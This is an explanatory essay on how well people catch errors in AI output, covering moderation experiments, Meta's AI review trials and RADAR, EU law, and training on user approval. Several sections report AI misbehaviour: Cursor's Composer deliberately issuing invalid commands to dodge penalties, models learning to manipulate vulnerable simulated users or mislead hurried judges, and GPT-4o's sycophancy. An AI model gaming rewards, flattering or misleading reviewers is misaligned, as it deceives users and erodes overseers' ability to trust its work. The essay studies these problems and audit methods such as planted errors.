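*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar comparison at Google DeepMind. Crowdworkers checked the factual accuracy of AI-written sentences with different kinds of help from an AI fact-checker. The results below cover the sentences on which the fact-checker was least confident.

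| Study | What people saw | Correct when AI was right | Correct when AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sekwenz and colleagues | One highlighted law and a reason | 86.7% | 46.0% |
| Sekwenz and colleagues | Arguments for and against several laws | 82.0% | 74.0% |
| Jain and colleagues | No AI help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Jain and colleagues | Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Jain and colleagues | Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Below 61.5% |

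Even without help, the fact-checkers did worse on the sentences the AI got wrong, presumably because those sentences were harder. Difficulty can't explain much of the gap in the German experiment, because the two illegal posts were versions of the same case.

People who saw one highlighted law also decided faster when it was right, taking a median of 204 seconds compared with 236. Based on the accuracy figures, they would give more correct answers overall if the AI was right more than about 86% of the time, although their advantage when it was right could be due to chance. A platform that considered only speed and average accuracy would therefore choose the highlighted label, even though people correct far fewer of the AI's mistakes with it.

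People had the most trouble when the AI suggested a law close to the right one, and much less when it suggested an irrelevant one. Moderators would therefore catch a smaller share of errors if better models' mistakes were mostly close ones like these. Asking moderators to explain their decisions might not reveal the problem, since Sekwenz and colleagues found no reliable drop in the quality of people's explanations when the AI was wrong.

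Seeing an AI's verdict doesn't always mislead most reviewers. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an AI assistant for people reviewing court cases, and the reviewers caught most of its mistakes. They relied on some wrong recommendations, but the right ones improved their accuracy more than the wrong ones reduced it.

### Suggestions that people believe come from AI

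An AI's suggestion can also change how people interpret the rest of a case. In *Power Echoes*, Li, Tu and colleagues (2026) asked 50 people to each judge 70 disputes between customers and businesses on Dianping, a Chinese review site. Half the participants also saw suggestions presented as "from AI", which the researchers had written using the votes and reasons of Dianping's volunteer moderators.

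In some disputes, the researchers inserted cues that shouldn't have decided the outcome, such as a threat, technical jargon or a web link that led nowhere. When people saw no suggestions, five kinds of cue shifted their support towards the business. The suggestions weakened four of these effects, including those of threats and jargon. One participant said the suggestion showed flaws in both sides' arguments.

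But the suggestions strengthened the effect of appeals to platform rules, and when they were shown, the empty links also shifted support towards businesses. One participant trusted the citations more "given the verification by AI", though no AI had verified anything. A moderator could make the same mistake with a real suggested label by assuming the software had already checked the facts.

Li and colleagues didn't vary how often the suggestions were wrong, so their experiment doesn't show how many errors people would catch.

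### Pre-filled answers

Researchers who hire people to label data often fill in an AI's answer first and ask the labelers to confirm it, much as a moderation queue might. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports. The researchers presented the figures as an AI's, but had chosen them themselves and knew which were wrong.

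Participants caught 82% of mistyped figures and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of the errors that could be spotted only by understanding the definitions in the instructions. Moderation depends heavily on interpreting rules, so the 31% rate may be the more relevant one. Participants spent about as long on wrong figures as on right ones (54 and 55 seconds), so a manager couldn't have used the timing to see where they were struggling.

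Half the participants had to type in the correct figure whenever they rejected one. They rejected slightly fewer figures than the other half and missed more errors, but they also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy didn't suffer. A moderation queue would create the same temptation to accept if accepting a label took one click but overturning it meant choosing another rule and writing a reason.

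Participants who began with three correct figures checked the next seven about as well as those who began with three wrong ones. That is reassuring, but three figures are a very short history compared with months of reliable labels. A bonus for the most accurate 10% made no meaningful difference.

When there is no single right answer, pre-filled labels can also make people agree with one another. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, had groups of five people label the themes in 200 quotations from conversations about health and vaccines. Without AI suggestions, 40% of GPT-4's labels were also chosen by at least three of the five people. With suggestions, 81% to 87% were. The share chosen by all five rose from 8% without suggestions to 38% when the screen highlighted GPT-4's labels.

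The suggestions didn't save time. People took an average of 54 seconds per quotation without them and 66 seconds with highlighted labels, though those with suggestions also had to answer an extra question about how useful the suggestions were.

Schroeder and colleagues then graded GPT-4 against the human labels. On a scale from 0 to 1, it scored 0.47 against labels from people who had worked alone and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. A platform that grades its AI against moderators who saw the AI's labels could overestimate its accuracy in the same way. An auditor who sees the label may also be too quick to agree with the moderator.

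### Letting the AI decide some posts alone

A platform can choose in advance which posts the AI may decide, rather than asking people to check every label. In *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (Lai, Carton and colleagues, 2022), 240 crowdworkers wrote keyword rules for when to trust a model that detected toxic comments. With these rules, a larger share of the comments the model flagged were toxic. On comments similar to the model's training data, combining the model with rules worked better than using the model or keyword rules alone. On unfamiliar comments, the combination still beat the model alone, but not keyword rules alone.

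The model was much weaker than current ones. When the researchers tried a version of it on a Reddit forum, the moderators asked them to shut it down because it flagged too many harmless comments. Vargas Penagos describes a similar problem with Reddit's Automoderator, which applies rules that moderators write. Automoderator made moderation more efficient, but moderators had to correct its mistakes and answer more complaints. Counting only the posts moderators handle per hour would leave out that work.

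Jain and colleagues used an AI's confidence to choose which sentences to give to people. The AI was right on 87.7% of all 1,918 sentences, compared with 80.6% for a majority vote of several people. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Leaving those 280 to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, and giving those people search results and evidence raised it to 91.3%.

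Reviewers also see errors more often under this arrangement. The AI mislabeled about 12% of all the sentences, but about 40% of those it sent to reviewers. However, about 125 of its roughly 236 errors were in sentences nobody reviewed, so even perfect reviewers would have missed more than half of them.

The best kind of help also changed as people improved with practice. In a later round, search results and evidence no longer improved their accuracy, and showing them the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate than when they worked alone.

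### Meta replaces reviewers

In January 2025, Meta said it would rely less on automated tools for moderation in the United States. By March 2026, it was introducing "more advanced AI systems", according to the *Guardian*, quoted in *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push* (Heer, 2026).

*Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) cites Meta as saying that AI did half of its content review. The 90% in the title refers to review work, not staff. *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (The News International, 2026) relays a *Financial Times* report that Meta aimed to automate more than 90% of the work for certain kinds of content by the end of 2026. *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (凤凰网科技, 2026), based on the same *Financial Times* story, says the change could save Meta billions of dollars a year and that people usually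 handle appeals.

Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, reports that by November employees were telling the *Guardian* that the AI misunderstood nuance, especially in languages other than English, and removed posts it shouldn't have. Meta replied that its latest systems find 10% more violations than people do and make 13% fewer mistakes when acting on them.

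If people made ten mistakes in a hundred decisions, 13% fewer would be 8.7. In its statement, Meta doesn't give the number of mistakes, explain who decided what counted as one, or say whether the people in the comparison worked alone or under a time target. An average could also hide poor results in particular languages. Meta may still be right to let the AI decide many posts by itself, but its figures don't show how well people catch the AI's errors.

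### What the Digital Services Act requires

Vargas Penagos explains that the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, requires human involvement at the complaint stage. The Act doesn't require a person to make or approve the first decision about a post. Users can challenge a decision free of charge for six months after it is made. Under Article 20(6), platforms must handle these complaints under the supervision of "appropriately qualified staff", and not solely by automated means.

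The wording of Article 20(6) allows very different arrangements, from individual moderators to a court-like body such as Meta's Oversight Board. Vargas Penagos cites Griffin and Stallman's argument that qualified staff should supervise the system as a whole and help improve it, instead of forming "an army of human reviewers". Like Article 14 of the AI Act, Article 20(6) sets no minimum share of errors that people must catch.

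Other EU laws add requirements for particular cases. The Copyright Directive requires human review of decisions to remove or block uploaded content. A separate regulation requires safeguards such as human oversight and verification when platforms use technical measures against terrorist content. EU data-protection law restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, and Vargas Penagos interprets the case law and guidance as an attempt to stop people from rubber-stamping automated decisions. But data-protection law allows automated decisions when other EU legislation permits them with suitable safeguards, as the Digital Services Act does for moderation.

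Platforms must also report publicly on their moderation, including their use of automation. According to Vargas Penagos, Meta's first reports under the Act described automated detection and said its reviewers received in-depth training, but gave very little detail about how that training was organised. The reports also did not make clear whether people or software handled appeals.

Even a complete count of human decisions would include those of a moderator who accepts every AI label without checking it. The share of decisions that platforms reverse after complaints is slightly more informative, but it covers only contested posts. It would also be misleadingly low if the people handling complaints simply agreed with the original labels.

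### The records that would show it

None of these experiments followed professional moderators while their AI improved, or compared moderators with and without a handling-time target. Platforms are in a much better position to do both. For each post, they could record the suggested label, whether the moderator saw it, the final decision, how many seconds it took, and the result of any audit or appeal.

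Experts could then estimate the detection rate, s, by rechecking a random sample of posts without seeing the AI's label or the moderator's decision. If 2% of labels were wrong, finding 50 wrong ones would take about 2,500 rechecks.

A platform could hide the AI's suggested label from moderators on some randomly chosen posts, to see whether they judge those posts better without it. It could also vary the time target among moderators who handle similar posts.

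## How time and acceptance targets change tools and models

The company that builds an AI tool controls what moderators, translators and clinicians see while they read a draft, although these users decide how closely to read it. The company can show the source beside the draft, ask users to confirm a risky detail, or offer a single button that accepts everything. Companies often choose between such designs by giving each to a different group of users and keeping the one that scores better.

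Suppose the maker of an AI scribe tries a version that prompts doctors to confirm every drug dose against the recording. Doctors take 20 seconds longer per note, so the tool saves less time. The company measures only time saved, so it drops the prompt, and the next report shows a faster tool. If the prompt had been catching wrong doses, those errors now reach patients without affecting the measure. This can happen even if nobody at the company wants weaker checking. After several rounds of such changes, the company could be left with the design that gives doctors the fewest reasons to check.

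A time score can penalize a feature that makes checking easier. Lijo points out that reviewers sometimes find it worthwhile to check more when errors become quicker to find. The table below uses Lijo's main example and assumes that linking each sentence to its source cuts the average time to find an error from five minutes to two and a half.

| Draft error rate (q) | Reviewer's time without links | Reviewer's time with links | Escape rate without links | Escape rate with links |
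|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 17.7 min | 11.6 min | 0.85% | 0.42% |
| 1% | 0.8 min | 2.2 min | 0.85% | 0.42% |

The links save time when drafts are poor, but they add 1.4 minutes of measured time per draft when drafts are good, because reviewers who would hardly check without them now find checking worth the effort. The links still save 1.2 minutes per draft overall, because only half as many errors escape. A company would keep the links if it tested them on an early model, but might remove them if it ran the same test on a better one.

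User ratings can push designers in the same direction. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites early evidence that people may dislike systems designed to reduce their over-reliance on AI.

### Meta's trial of AI patches

Meta ran an experiment in which extra checking counted against a tool. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (Maddila, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2025) describes the tool, which reads a reviewer's comment on a code change and drafts a patch to address it. The author of the change can apply the patch instead of writing a fix.

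Before releasing the system widely, Meta ran what it called safety trials, a term borrowed from medicine. In these trials, "safety" meant that reviews shouldn't take longer. The company measured how long a change spent in review (including waiting), how long reviewers had it open on their screens, and the total time until someone closed it.

The first trial ran from 17 October to 21 November 2024. Meta randomly assigned engineers' work to a version with GPT-4o patches or one without AI patches. Changes spent 5.5% longer in review with the patches. The paper's text also gives 5.5% for the increase in reviewers' viewing time, but its table gives 6.7%. The text lists the same p-value for viewing time as for time in review, so its 5.5% for viewing time is probably a copying mistake. Total time rose by 3.0%, which could have been due to chance.

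Meta withdrew the feature and investigated. Reviews took longer when more patches were on the screen, even if reviewers neither accepted nor rejected them. Engineers explained that they felt they had to vet any AI patch generated in response to their review comments before approving the change.

Meta then collapsed the patches so that reviewers had to click to see them, but authors still saw them in full. In a second trial, from late November to mid-December, time in review was 0.42% longer than without AI patches, and viewing time was 1.24% longer. Neither difference was statistically significant, and Maddila and colleagues describe the new design as safe.

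Collapsing the patches probably reduced the delay, but the trials don't show by how much. A rough calculation from the reported p-value gives a range for time in review from about 4% shorter to 5% longer. Meta also compared each design only against showing no patches, not against the other design.

There is a good case for Meta's decision. The code's authors, who knew it best, still saw every patch and decided whether to use it. Meta showed them a patch only if it had passed automated tests and other checks or a reviewer had approved it. A person still had to review each change, although Meta has since begun approving some low-risk changes automatically. Maddila and colleagues also suggest that perhaps reviewers shouldn't be responsible for fixing authors' code, since experienced reviewers already have heavy workloads.

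Acceptance hardly changed either. In the first trial, authors applied patches for 10.71% of the comments that called for a code change, compared with 10.53% in the second. This suggests that reviewers had not been talking authors out of many bad patches, since acceptance should then have risen once reviewers stopped looking at them. But authors might also have accepted a similar share of patches while choosing worse ones.

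Neither trial measured errors in the finished code, so we can't tell whether the extra checking was worthwhile. If vetting added a minute to each review and stopped one faulty patch in every 200 reviews, for example, it would have saved time overall as long as each fault took more than 200 minutes to deal with later. If the vetting found nothing, Meta was right to stop encouraging it. The trials show that Meta treated checking as a harm to be removed, but they don't show that its code got worse.

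Google chose the opposite design for a similar system. Its reviewers see the AI's fix as soon as they write a comment, and approve it before it goes to the author. Maddila and colleagues note that Google reported how often people approved and applied the fixes, but not how much time reviewers spent approving them.

After the trials, Meta released two models trained on its own code. The goal was acceptance, and review time was the safety measure. Authors applied patches for 16.13% of the relevant comments with one model and 19.75% with the other. The patches had probably improved, because in separate tests the share that exactly matched an engineer's fix rose from 59% with GPT-4o to 63% and 68% with Meta's models. Both models had learned from fixes written by engineers, whereas other developers train their models on acceptance itself.

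### Models that learn from acceptance

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output and receives a score called a reward, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. If the reward comes from users' approval, the model learns to produce whatever users approve, including errors they don't notice.

Cursor, which makes AI coding software, has published two accounts of training on users' behaviour. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain describe a model that suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer accepts by pressing Tab. The model handles more than 400 million requests a day, and Cursor uses the accepted and rejected suggestions to improve it.

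Developers' definition of acceptance can penalise careful reading. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an experiment with an open-source coding tool in which pressing Tab counted as acceptance. If the programmer made another edit or didn't press Tab within ten seconds, the tool reported a rejection. By that rule, a suggestion accepted unread after one second would count as accepted, but one the programmer studied for 12 seconds before accepting would count as rejected. Ten seconds may be plenty for half a line of code, but a similar limit on longer drafts would reward those that people approve at a glance.

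Cursor's newer account, *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (March 2026), concerns Composer, a model that carries out whole coding tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain that the company turns users' responses into rewards and can release a new version every five hours, after testing it for serious regressions. In one comparison, the model's edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in the user's code, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages.

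Composer also learned to avoid bad scores. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the model issued an invalid command, so the model learned to issue one deliberately when it was likely to fail a task. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that the model was making fewer edits and changed the reward. The original reward had led the model to interrupt people more, so a badly chosen reward doesn't always remove the pauses in which people might check the work.

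Cursor argues that real users are harder to fool than a simulated test, because they are trying to get something done. That is persuasive for failures users notice, such as a program that won't run. But users would also keep code with a security hole that no one has found, and that would count in the model's favour.

Mitchell and colleagues describe how such training could weaken checking further. If a tired reviewer approves a plan because it reads smoothly, and the developer treats that approval as a success, the model learns to produce confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim. Reviewers then find it harder to spot problems, and their next approvals become even less reliable as training data.

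They present this as a possibility and don't test it. They consider the objection that people can give low ratings to answers that discourage checking, and reply that users often prefer fluent, agreeable answers, even when those answers make them less sceptical.

An experiment suggests that a few careless reviewers could be enough to teach a model to manipulate them. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on feedback from simulated users, some of whom were vulnerable to manipulation. Even when only 2% were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else. A company that checked a random sample of conversations could easily miss this. Real users may be harder to identify or manipulate than simulated ones.

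### OpenAI's sycophantic update

OpenAI has described a case in which users' approval outweighed other evidence. On 25 April 2025, it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic. The model flattered people, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The ratings may therefore not have been the main cause.

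The release decision is clearer evidence than the training. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model, and OpenAI's standard tests generally looked good. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI weighed the testers' doubts against the positive results and released the model.

Afterwards, it promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". It corrected the mistake within days because the fault was obvious across millions of conversations. Users would complain less about a translation model that occasionally left out a "not", because that error is harder to notice.

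### Training against judges in a hurry

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training language models on human approval makes their errors harder for people to detect. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually trains a second model to predict people's judgments and uses its predictions as the reward.

One small language model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and another wrote programs. Both models are now long out of date. People judged the outputs without knowing whether they came from before or after training. For the questions, 35 people had three minutes to judge each answer, while the ten students who judged the programs had ten minutes each and could run their own tests.

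After the models were trained, people approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of their outputs, but the outputs were barely more likely to be correct. People also became worse at rejecting wrong outputs.

| Task and source of the reward | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, from judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
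| Questions, from people's general preferences between chatbots | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, from passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

For the programs, the detection rate (s) fell from about 70% to 52%, even though the judges spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (an average of 558 seconds instead of 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Those programs were harder to read, and many faulty ones passed all the tests the judges wrote. When Wen and colleagues trained the models on actual correctness instead, accuracy improved and the wrong outputs misled people much less.

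*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2025) examined the experiment's code and found serious problems. The code cut the passages so short during training that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model never saw the passage, so it could reward a convincing argument but couldn't check whether the answer was right.

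They repeated the training with general chatbot preferences as the reward, using a newer model and the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed at around 50%. They didn't rerun the other question-answering setup, the tests with human judges or the programming task, though they found that about a third of the programming problems had also been cut short.

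Chandna and colleagues still accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. They doubt that the original experiment shows how strong the incentive is when developers train on judgments from paid annotators, whom they distinguish from ordinary users. Carroll had also worked on the study with simulated users.

Workplace approvals can have a flaw similar to the one in the original experiment. A reviewer who approves a translation without opening the source rewards text that sounds right, whether or not it is accurate. The repeated experiment suggests that a model can learn to be accurate instead if whatever assigns the reward has access to the source. A developer who trains on approvals should therefore find out whether reviewers looked at the source first.

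### When a target would weaken checking

*Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) states Goodhart's law, that a measure can stop being a good measure when it becomes a target. But a time target doesn't always weaken checking. The loop works as described only if the score counts checking time against the tool and leaves out errors that get past checking, and if the company uses that score to decide which designs or models to keep. Even then, removing the checking does harm only if it was catching errors worth the time.

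Meta's trial meets all of these conditions except possibly the last, which it didn't test. Review time counted against the patches, the trial didn't measure errors in the finished code, and the company changed the design because of the result. The GPT-4o update fits less well because its ratings measured approval rather than time, and OpenAI's other tests covered many kinds of failure, but not the one that occurred.

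Escaped errors are easy to leave out because software records time and clicks automatically but doesn't record these errors. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) calls a similar difference the "measurability gap", which it defines as how far metrics can capture an AI agent's performance, minus how far anyone can measure, reward and enforce checking. The wider the gap, the more a company that relies on its dashboards will favour output over checking.

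Competition could have the same effect without any dashboard. Cao (2026), in *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection*, argues that buyers stop inspecting work when an inspection costs more than its reliability multiplied by the difference in value between good and bad work. Suppose good work is worth $40 more than bad work and an inspection costs $15. If the inspection is 50% reliable, it is worth $20 and the buyer pays for it. If more polished AI output reduces that reliability to 30%, the inspection is worth $12 and the buyer stops. Suppliers who check carefully then have higher costs but can't charge more.

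Cao is mainly concerned with whether buyers can distinguish work that took years of learning from cheap AI output, but the same calculation applies to finding errors and predicts where checking should survive. In law, court sanctions for fabricated citations give lawyers a reason to check. Cao also considers checking intact in clinical medicine because patient safety is at stake and doctors still review AI drafts. But this doesn't show that doctors catch the errors, and the physicians in Biro's simulation missed most of them despite reviewing every message.

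AI companies treat human review as a bottleneck in their own research, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026). At Anthropic, AI monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of AI agents' work a week, and people review about 50 of them. Reviewing so few may still be a sensible use of limited attention if the monitors and the AI reviewers that look first choose well. The number also doesn't show that time targets led to so little human review, because the volume of work has outgrown what people could read.

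### Firms that also count errors

If leaving errors out of the score drives the loop, companies that track incidents or reversals should preserve more checking than companies that track only speed. Nobody appears to have published a direct test, which would compare similar firms that use the same AI tools but different scores.

The company data on code review are mixed. At Faros's clients, merges without review rose even though the companies recorded incidents. At the firms Chen and Stratton studied, which also monitored their engineering, review kept pace with the extra code. Neither dataset shows whether managers used the error figures when they chose tools or set targets. Tracking incidents won't protect human checking if promotions and tool purchases depend on speed.

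Cursor comes closer to counting reversals, because it measures whether edits remain in the code. That is better than counting clicks, since a user who accepts a faulty edit and deletes it an hour later no longer counts as satisfied. The measure still depends on someone finding the fault, and Jackson and colleagues don't say how long an edit has to remain in the code. Composer usually receives feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. If a bug takes a month to cause an outage, Cursor could have released more than 140 newer versions by then.

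## What keeps checking effective

An organisation can find out how well its reviewers check drafts by planting known errors and counting how many they catch. This is faster than waiting for outages and complaints.

### Fake weapons and planted errors

At many airports, software adds stored X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs to the images of passengers' bags. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) explain in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that these fake threats make targets less rare, give screeners regular feedback, and give the airport a detection rate for each screener. Under EU rules, screeners at many airports must retrain and pass a test before returning to work if their detection rate falls below a minimum.

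At one European airport, screeners caught 88% of the fake threats, but they probably catch a smaller share of real ones. When 51 screeners rated 600 of the fake images, they judged 34% unrealistic, for instance because a gun lay on top of a small purse, where no terrorist would put it. They judged 65% of the images unrealistic when the object was added to loose items in a tray, and 8% when it was added to a bag. Screeners who catch more fake threats also do better on certification tests, so the detection rate is more useful for comparing screeners than for estimating how many real weapons get through.

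In a similar test, US clinical laboratories must process samples whose results are known but withheld from them alongside patients' samples, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report by the safety lab Apollo Research. Apollo proposes that AI companies do the same with their agents' work, by planting flaws such as code with a hidden backdoor and reporting the share that gets past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers. Companies have begun to test the monitors this way, but none has published such a test of the human reviewers.

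Suppose 1% of a company's drafts contain a real error, and the company plants errors in 5%. A reviewer then encounters about six errors per hundred drafts instead of one. If each planted error takes ten minutes to write and record, a batch of 1,000 drafts requires 500 minutes for its 50 planted errors. If reviewers catch 80% of these and spend five minutes on each one they catch before the software reveals that it was planted, they use another 200 minutes. Planting errors therefore adds 0.7 minutes of work per draft.

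Spending 700 minutes on planted errors is a lot if the only aim is to keep people alert. If planting raised the detection rate from 70% to 80%, reviewers would catch eight of the ten real errors instead of seven. The time is worth spending only if missing that one extra error would lose more than about 12 hours.

Planting errors is more worthwhile as a way to measure detection. Fifty planted errors are enough to estimate an 80% detection rate to within about 11 percentage points. Someone would have to recheck all 1,000 drafts to find even ten real errors. In the QE4PE translation experiment, planted errors also showed a benefit of highlighting that did not appear in the average quality scores.

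Reviewers would miss ten of the 50 planted errors. If nobody removed those ten, the finished work would contain 12 errors instead of two. Software that automatically restores the correct text, and fails 1% of the time, would reduce the extra errors to 0.1 per 1,000 drafts. A hospital might find even that rate unacceptable if the error were a wrong drug dose. It could instead plant errors only in copies of old notes that never reach a patient's record.

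The detection rate also depends on which errors the organisation plants. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI's ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts disagreed with 29% of the ratings off by two points and 55% of those off by four. An organisation could therefore inflate its detection rate by planting only large errors.

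The experts often noticed a problem without acting on it. They disagreed with 44% of all planted errors, but revised their own ratings in only 21% of those cases, compared with 17% when the AI was right. They also disagreed with 10% of the correct ratings. Planting errors could increase such false alarms, as short bursts of frequent targets did in the laboratory.

### A bonus for finding them

Planted errors can also solve the problem that a bonus for correct work must grow as real errors become rarer. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* proposes paying a bonus b for each planted error that the reviewer corrects. If a share ρ (rho) of drafts contain one, the return to a little more effort is

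**ρ × b × s′(e)**

The bonus needed to motivate checking no longer depends on the real error rate, q. In the earlier example, when q was 1%, an employer who wanted eight minutes of checking had to pay about $2,500 per correct draft. If 5% of drafts contain planted errors, a bonus of about $500 for each planted error caught has the same effect. The employer pays it on about four drafts in a hundred, or $20 per draft on average, and this doesn't rise if q falls to 0.1%.

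Twenty dollars is still a lot to pay for effort that the reviewer values at $8. The scheme also doesn't show whether eight minutes of checking is worthwhile. When drafts are very good, it may pay people to look for errors that are rarely there.

In the paper's tests on survey and protein data, the scheme achieved the same statistical precision as the alternatives for roughly 70% to 80% less money. But the tests used simulated workers who responded to pay exactly as the theory assumes. Real people might respond differently. When participants in another study checked pre-filled emissions figures, a bonus for the most accurate tenth made no meaningful difference.

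Reviewers must also be unable to recognise a planted error without checking the draft. The paper suggests planting mistakes the AI made in the past, because they look natural. However, a collection of past mistakes includes only those somebody found, so it leaves out the kind reviewers most often miss.

### Making errors quicker to find

An employer can also make checking easier. In Lijo's model, making the AI more accurate doesn't reduce the rate at which errors escape detection while checking is still worthwhile, but shortening the search for errors does.

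Experiments suggest that people are more likely to check AI output when checking takes less effort. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) summarises a 2023 study by Vasconcelos and colleagues, which found that explanations kept people from accepting wrong AI suggestions only when the explanations made checking easier or more worthwhile than trusting the AI. An explanation that takes as much effort to follow as the original problem therefore does little to help the reviewer.

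Later work supports showing people the evidence rather than the AI's opinion of it. Jain and colleagues tested nine kinds of AI help on the sentences where the AI was least confident, and only search results with quoted passages significantly improved accuracy. When people saw two AI arguments for opposite verdicts, they didn't over-rely on the AI, but they were no more accurate than people without help, even when the AI had the right answer.

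Providing a link doesn't ensure that people check properly, though. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), 87% of participants used at least one fact-checking tool while searching for information with a chatbot, but participants treated a single source that agreed with the chatbot as sufficient. Some used the same chatbot to check its own answer. A reviewer who opens a link and sees the right drug name could miss that the source gives a different dose.

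Omissions are harder still, because there is no sentence to link. Another AI can search for them, with mixed results. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems. The best system caught 71, and all of them together caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions. Litvak didn't count false alarms, so it isn't clear how much time people would spend dismissing them.

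Automated tests take less effort to repeat than human checks, and fatigue doesn't affect them. But they find only the failures their authors thought of, and if an agent misinterprets the task, its tests may contain the same error. Someone still has to read the tests, or at least compare the list of tested cases with the requirements.

Splitting a long code change into short ones helps if the pieces are easier to check than the whole. Singh and colleagues' experiment suggests that they often are, because developers accepted more faulty revisions when the code was complex. A team could limit how many lines an agent may submit at once, but it would then have more requests to handle, and reviewers could miss a fault that arises only when two changes run together.

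### Judging before seeing the draft

A reviewer who forms a view before reading the draft has something to compare it with. Jain and colleagues cite research in which people relied less on wrong advice when they had to make an initial decision before seeing it.

*Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe* (Talwalkar, 2026) describes a version of this at Yale's medical school. All 104 first-year students interviewed and examined an actor playing a patient, then wrote a note. 47 volunteers then saw a note that Abridge's scribe had drafted from a recording of the encounter, and submitted a second version of their own note with any changes they thought necessary. Older students scored both versions on ten elements without knowing which was which.

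The scores barely changed. The largest difference was in the statement of the patient's main complaint. After students saw the AI's note, the number of fully acceptable statements fell from 21 to 16, and the number of unacceptable ones rose from three to seven. Only eight of the 47 AI notes included how long the symptoms had lasted in that section, which the scoring required, so some students may have shortened a good statement to match a worse one. The difference could also be due to chance, since there were ten elements and it was on the edge of statistical significance.

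More than half the students agreed that the AI's note left out important details. Their own notes may have helped them see the gaps, since they could compare two documents instead of relying on memory. But no group saw the AI's note first, so the study can't show that writing their own notes first helped students catch omissions.

Writing the whole note first also uses up the time a scribe is supposed to save. A doctor could instead write down just the main complaint, the affected side and any new drug doses before opening the draft. If that took 20 seconds and the scribe saved a minute per note, the doctor would still save 40 seconds. Talwalkar's study didn't test this shorter version.

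### Too many drafts for the available time

None of these methods works if reviewers don't have time to use them. According to Naito's *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), the number of drafts multiplied by the minutes each one needs must not exceed the reviewers' available minutes.

Naito cites research on patent examiners whose promotions left them less time for each application. They then searched less and granted more patents, and the patents they granted were less often valid. This is some of the best evidence from real work that allowing less time weakens checking. But it doesn't involve AI, and a promotion can change more than the time an examiner has.

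Hiring more reviewers only delays overload. If review work grows by 30% a year, doubling a fixed team postpones the overload by only 2.6 years. Limiting how much work comes in stops the growth itself. Naito focuses mainly on patent offices, courts and journals, which have to deal with whatever people submit. A company can limit incoming work more easily, because it decides how many changes its own agents may propose.

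The alternative is to let some drafts through without human review. Meta does this with RADAR, short for Risk Aware Diff Auto Review. Nagappan explains that the system first excludes certain code, such as any subject to financial-reporting rules. A model then estimates how likely each change is to cause an incident. Usually only the safest 5% of changes written by people are eligible, but for some trusted automated sources the safest 50% are. An AI reviewer must also rate its confidence that the change is safe at 8 out of 10 or higher, and automated checks must pass. Simple mechanical changes can skip some of these steps.

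RADAR has reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them. Engineers reverted RADAR-reviewed changes a third as often as other changes, and the incident rate for RADAR-reviewed changes was one fiftieth as high.

These ratios don't show that human review was unnecessary, because RADAR selects the safest changes. If a hospital sent its healthiest patients home without having a doctor see them, they would also die less often than the patients it admitted. In Nagappan's example of how the risk model works, the riskiest 10% of changes include 60% of those that cause incidents, so their incident rate is 13.5 times that of the remaining 90%. Much of the gap could exist before RADAR or a person reviews anything.

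The ratios also cover every change RADAR reviewed, including about 200,000 it didn't merge. A fair test would send a random share of eligible changes to people and compare the results. Nagappan acknowledges that Meta didn't assign changes at random.

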